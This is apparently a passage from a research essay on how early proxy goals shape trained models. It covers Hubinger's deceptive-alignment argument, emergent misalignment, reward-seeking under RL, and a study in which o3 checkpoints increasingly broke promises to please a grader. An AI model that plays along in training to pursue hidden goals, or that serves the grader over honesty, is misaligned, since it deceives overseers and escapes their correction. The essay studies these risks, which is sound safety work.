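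*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) directly supports the first half of this argument. It studies an agent trained to take the shortest path to a piece of cheese using reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes, and in the other episodes it was equally likely to be anywhere. During training, the agent first moved up or left with equal probability. It then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese.

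This agent gave up its proxy, probably because the corner was often the wrong place to go. The CoinRun agent kept going right, probably because that always worked. As with two cues for one label, a system may learn a proxy first and later drop it.

### Path dependence

Path dependence is how sensitive a model's final behaviour is to the details of its training, including the order in which it learned things. If path dependence is high, similar training runs can produce very different models, and a proxy learned early may determine which one we get. If it is low, similar runs converge on essentially the same solution, and only the properties of that solution matter, such as how simple it is.

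Hubinger finds evidence both for and against path dependence, meaning that the course of training affects what a model ends up learning. Copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalised in completely different ways, and RL runs with identical settings can succeed or fail. But networks that grok an arithmetic task reach the exact solution whatever they were doing before, and another study found that gradient descent finds particular solutions about as often as random sampling of weights does. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence but considers high path dependence plausible too.

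A consistent learning order is not evidence of high path dependence. The Pythia models learned n-grams on nearly the same schedule whatever their random starting weights, so those runs took nearly the same path. To find out whether the path matters, researchers have to change it and compare the finished models. Lampinen and colleagues did this by training networks on the parity first. The change narrowed the gap in how strongly the networks represented the two features but didn't close it, which shows some path dependence in features rather than goals.

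### Hubinger's two cases

Hubinger analyzes deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can survive training and pursue a different goal later. Hubinger assumes training so varied that a model must fully understand what its designers want. In CoinRun, for instance, the designers would move the coin around. Several kinds of model could then behave perfectly in training, and we couldn't tell them apart by watching them.

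With high path dependence, Hubinger compares the routes to three of them. All start with a model that has learned rough proxies.

- **Internal alignment:** training perfects the proxies before the model understands the training process. Hubinger thinks this unlikely, because each improvement to a proxy brings less reward than the last, and learning about the world usually pays better.
- **Corrigible alignment:** training replaces the proxies with a pointer to the model's own understanding of what the designers want. The pointer is hard to get right. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a pointer to its mother that fails if the first thing it sees is a person.
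- **Deceptive alignment:** training extends the proxies into long-term goals. A model that wants coins forever, and knows that it is in training, has a reason to do whatever training rewards until it can safely go after coins.

Hubinger considers the last route the shortest because it needs only a small change and immediately puts all the model's knowledge of its training to use. This route also preserves the early proxy. Once the model behaves well for strategic reasons, its reward no longer depends on which long-term goal it has, so training puts almost no pressure on that goal to change.

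If path dependence is low, Hubinger's argument depends on which kind of model is simplest to specify, rather than on the proxies learned early. An internally aligned model must contain a full description of the intended goal, which is longer for more complicated goals. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one, and work out how to behave as it goes. That reasoning takes computation, so a bias toward fast models would count against the deceptive model.

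Hubinger's concern therefore doesn't depend on learning order, which matters only in the first case. The second case has a different weakness, because it relies on the length of a goal's description inside a network, which frequency, linearity and the order of input statistics don't measure. We can't infer from a network's bias toward smooth functions that it would favor "coins forever" over "do what the user asks".

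### If the model understands the goal first

The first case begins with a model that has learned very little, but a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text before anyone rewards it. It probably already has concepts such as following instructions and avoiding harm. Fine-tuning may then only have to connect the model's behaviour to those concepts, and a separate proxy would be unnecessary. This reply is plausible because the experiments on fine-tuning showed that pretraining can make an abstract property easy to use.

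It also challenges the step from proxies to long-term goals. Let $a$ be how far the model's goals reach beyond the current episode, and $b$ how well it understands its own training. Playing along strategically requires both, so suppose that it adds $ab$ to the reward. Long-term goals also distract from the current task, at a cost of $ca$. The gradients of the total reward $R=ab-ca$ are

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial a}=b-c,\qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial b}=a.$$

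While $b$ is below $c$, training shortens the model's goals. If $c$ were zero, this would be a saddle like those in linear networks, which delay learning but don't prevent it. With $c$ above zero, the model gets past this point only if $b$ grows for some other reason. Hubinger gives two such reasons. Language models learn about machine learning from their training text, and an agent that acts in the world needs to know its own situation. The disagreement is then about whether $b$ grows before or after the model has settled on the intended goal.

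One objection to the reply is that a partial understanding of the intended goal may itself be a proxy. Human raters have biases and will sometimes reward a flattering answer over a true one. A model that understands both "be honest" and "say what raters like" will earn more reward by following the second. Defenders of the reply can answer that a model can't scheme against a goal it doesn't distinguish from its own, and that training will correct its mistakes and so improve its understanding. But this requires training examples where the two goals differ and raters reward the intended one.

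The closest evidence comes from Warstadt and colleagues, who found that RoBERTa could represent most of the linguistic cues they tested long before it relied on them more than on surface cues. But the model was using these cues to classify sentences, and the same may not hold for goals.

### Narrow training, broad misconduct

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that Turner, Soligo and their colleagues found this in 2025 across model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning could change the weights only in a very restricted way. The 2026 paper describes the reason as still contested.

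The two-cue model suggests part of an answer. Suppose that a model learns to give bad medical advice, and that its tendency to give bad advice has two adjustable parts:

$$s=w_{\text{all}}+w_{\text{med}}\,m,$$

where $m$ is 1 for medical questions and 0 for others. If every training example is medical, both weights receive the same gradient and grow equally. Asked about investments, the model then shows half of the change. If its internal signal for bad advice in general is three times as strong as its signal for bad medical advice, the general part takes nine tenths of the change. Nothing in the data tells the model to keep the behaviour to medicine, just as nothing tells the bird classifier to ignore the background. Examples of good advice on other subjects would.

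Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for alternative outcomes by varying the learning schedule on one narrow task. They found no strong run that matched the original's training loss and was better aligned on other questions. They could also predict how aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning from its internal activity on those questions before fine-tuning. In this setting the starting point seems to matter more than the route, which is closer to low path dependence. (Pretraining produced that starting point, so the route may still matter over the whole of training.)

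*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect much more brittle. A few good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign and realign the model repeatedly. A tendency that later training can repeatedly remove and restore is unlikely to be an early goal that locks itself in. The measurements are also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites a study in which scores shifted substantially when different judges rated the same outputs.

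### What reinforcement learning makes more common

We can write down how a trait spreads under an idealised form of RL in which the probability of each response grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. If a share $p$ of responses show the trait, and those responses earn $\Delta$ more reward on average than the others, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

The trait can spread without causing the reward, as long as some responses show it and it tends to accompany whatever does cause the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a more general version of this idea, the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In a setting where a trait was correlated with the quality of actions but didn't affect the reward itself, the equation tracked the trait closely.

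The factor $p$ makes a trait's initial frequency important. A trait in 0.1% of responses spreads about 250 times more slowly at first than one in half of them. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* lists such "rich-get-richer dynamics" among the effects of a model's state before RL. If two strategies always earn the same reward, the equation leaves their ratio unchanged, so whichever was more common before RL stays more common.

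### Siding with the grader

One possible proxy goal is approval from the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs during RL. When the grader rewards what users want, a model that seeks its approval behaves just like one that aims to serve users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two goals by changing what models believed about the grader.

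Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise. The more the copies' behaviour differed in line with the grader's preferences, the more the model was following the grader. The researchers also tested the method on three models, each trained to please a different authority, and it correctly identified which authority each model was serving.

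They applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a run that trained capabilities without safety training:

| o3 checkpoint | Broke promise if grader rewards finishing | Broke promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

(The last column is the difference in $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$, where $r$ is the rate of broken promises, calculated here from the rounded rates.)

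The late model might simply have acted more on anything it had read. To check this, Højmark and colleagues used neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 coding tests. Averaged over the tests, the model became more likely to side with the grader during RL, while the results of conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little. Training another model to cheat on tests also raised its average shift towards the grader, from 33 to 86 percentage points.

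These results don't fit the simple version of the argument, in which the first goal a system learns continues to control its behavior. The tendency to side with the grader grew stronger late in training. Siding with the grader requires a model to represent the grader and work out what it rewards, so it is probably a more complex strategy than most early proxies. Kasetty and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale when more data moved networks from relying on a digit's shape to relying on a complicated watermark. The checkpoints don't show whether the early model's habits persisted beneath the later behavior, or whether the late model valued approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. On tests designed to elicit reasoning about graders, both checkpoints reasoned openly about them in about 30% of transcripts, which suggests that $b$, a model's understanding of its training,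 is no longer negligible.

The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the blogger vigji tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and found no such effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it weakens the case that RL automatically produces grader-following.

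### Why varied training might favour a general strategy

A strategy that works everywhere gets reinforced everywhere. Suppose that training is spread evenly over $N$ environments, and that each has its own local trick that earns as much reward as a general strategy of seeking reward. Each of $T$ steps strengthens the general strategy by a factor $e^{\alpha}$, but strengthens a local trick only if the step takes place in its environment. The ratio of the general strategy $g$ to a local trick $l$ is then

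$$\frac{g(T)}{l(T)}=\frac{g(0)}{l(0)}\,e^{\alpha T(1-1/N)}.$$

If the general strategy starts out a thousand times weaker than the local trick and $\alpha T=10$, training in one environment leaves it a thousand times weaker. With two environments it reaches 15% of the local trick's strength, and with ten it becomes eight times as strong. This assumes the model uses even a rare strategy often enough for training to reinforce it.

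*Physics of RL* studies a toy model of this kind and hypothesises that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, a strategy that starts out rarer can still become dominant if training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. The researchers verified the framework across RL pipelines and models, so others could use it to test whether more diverse training favours reward-seeking.

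Reward-seeking is one of several strategies that work across environments. A reader commenting on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well. Doing what the user asks is another general strategy, and the formula gives it the same advantage as reward-seeking unless the grader rewards something else. Varied training may therefore remove narrow proxies like "go right" without determining whether the system learns to pursue the intended goal or the grader's approval.

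### From cues to goals

The experiments on images and text support some steps of the argument much better than others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Simple proxies come first | Tested in image classifiers, language models and a small RL agent |
| A proxy lasts if training never contradicts it | Tested in classifiers; the CoinRun agent also fits |
| Changing the order changes the finished model | Tested for features in small networks; an analogy for goals |
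| Siding with the grader grows during RL | Tested on o3; not reproduced on Olmo 3 |
| An early proxy becomes a long-term goal that the model conceals | Theoretical argument, untested by these experiments |

The analogy is weakest in the last row. A bird classifier that relies on the background doesn't try to bring about more photographs of water, and it has no means of protecting that reliance. Its proxy lasts only as long as the training data don't contradict it. In Hubinger's argument, an early goal survives even when the data contradict it, because the model understands the training process and works around it. We can't infer how likely that is from the order in which networks learn frequencies, pixel statistics or n-grams. A more direct test would be to train agents on two proxy goals in opposite orders, give them the same further training and the same total data, and then see which goal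 each one pursues when the two conflict.
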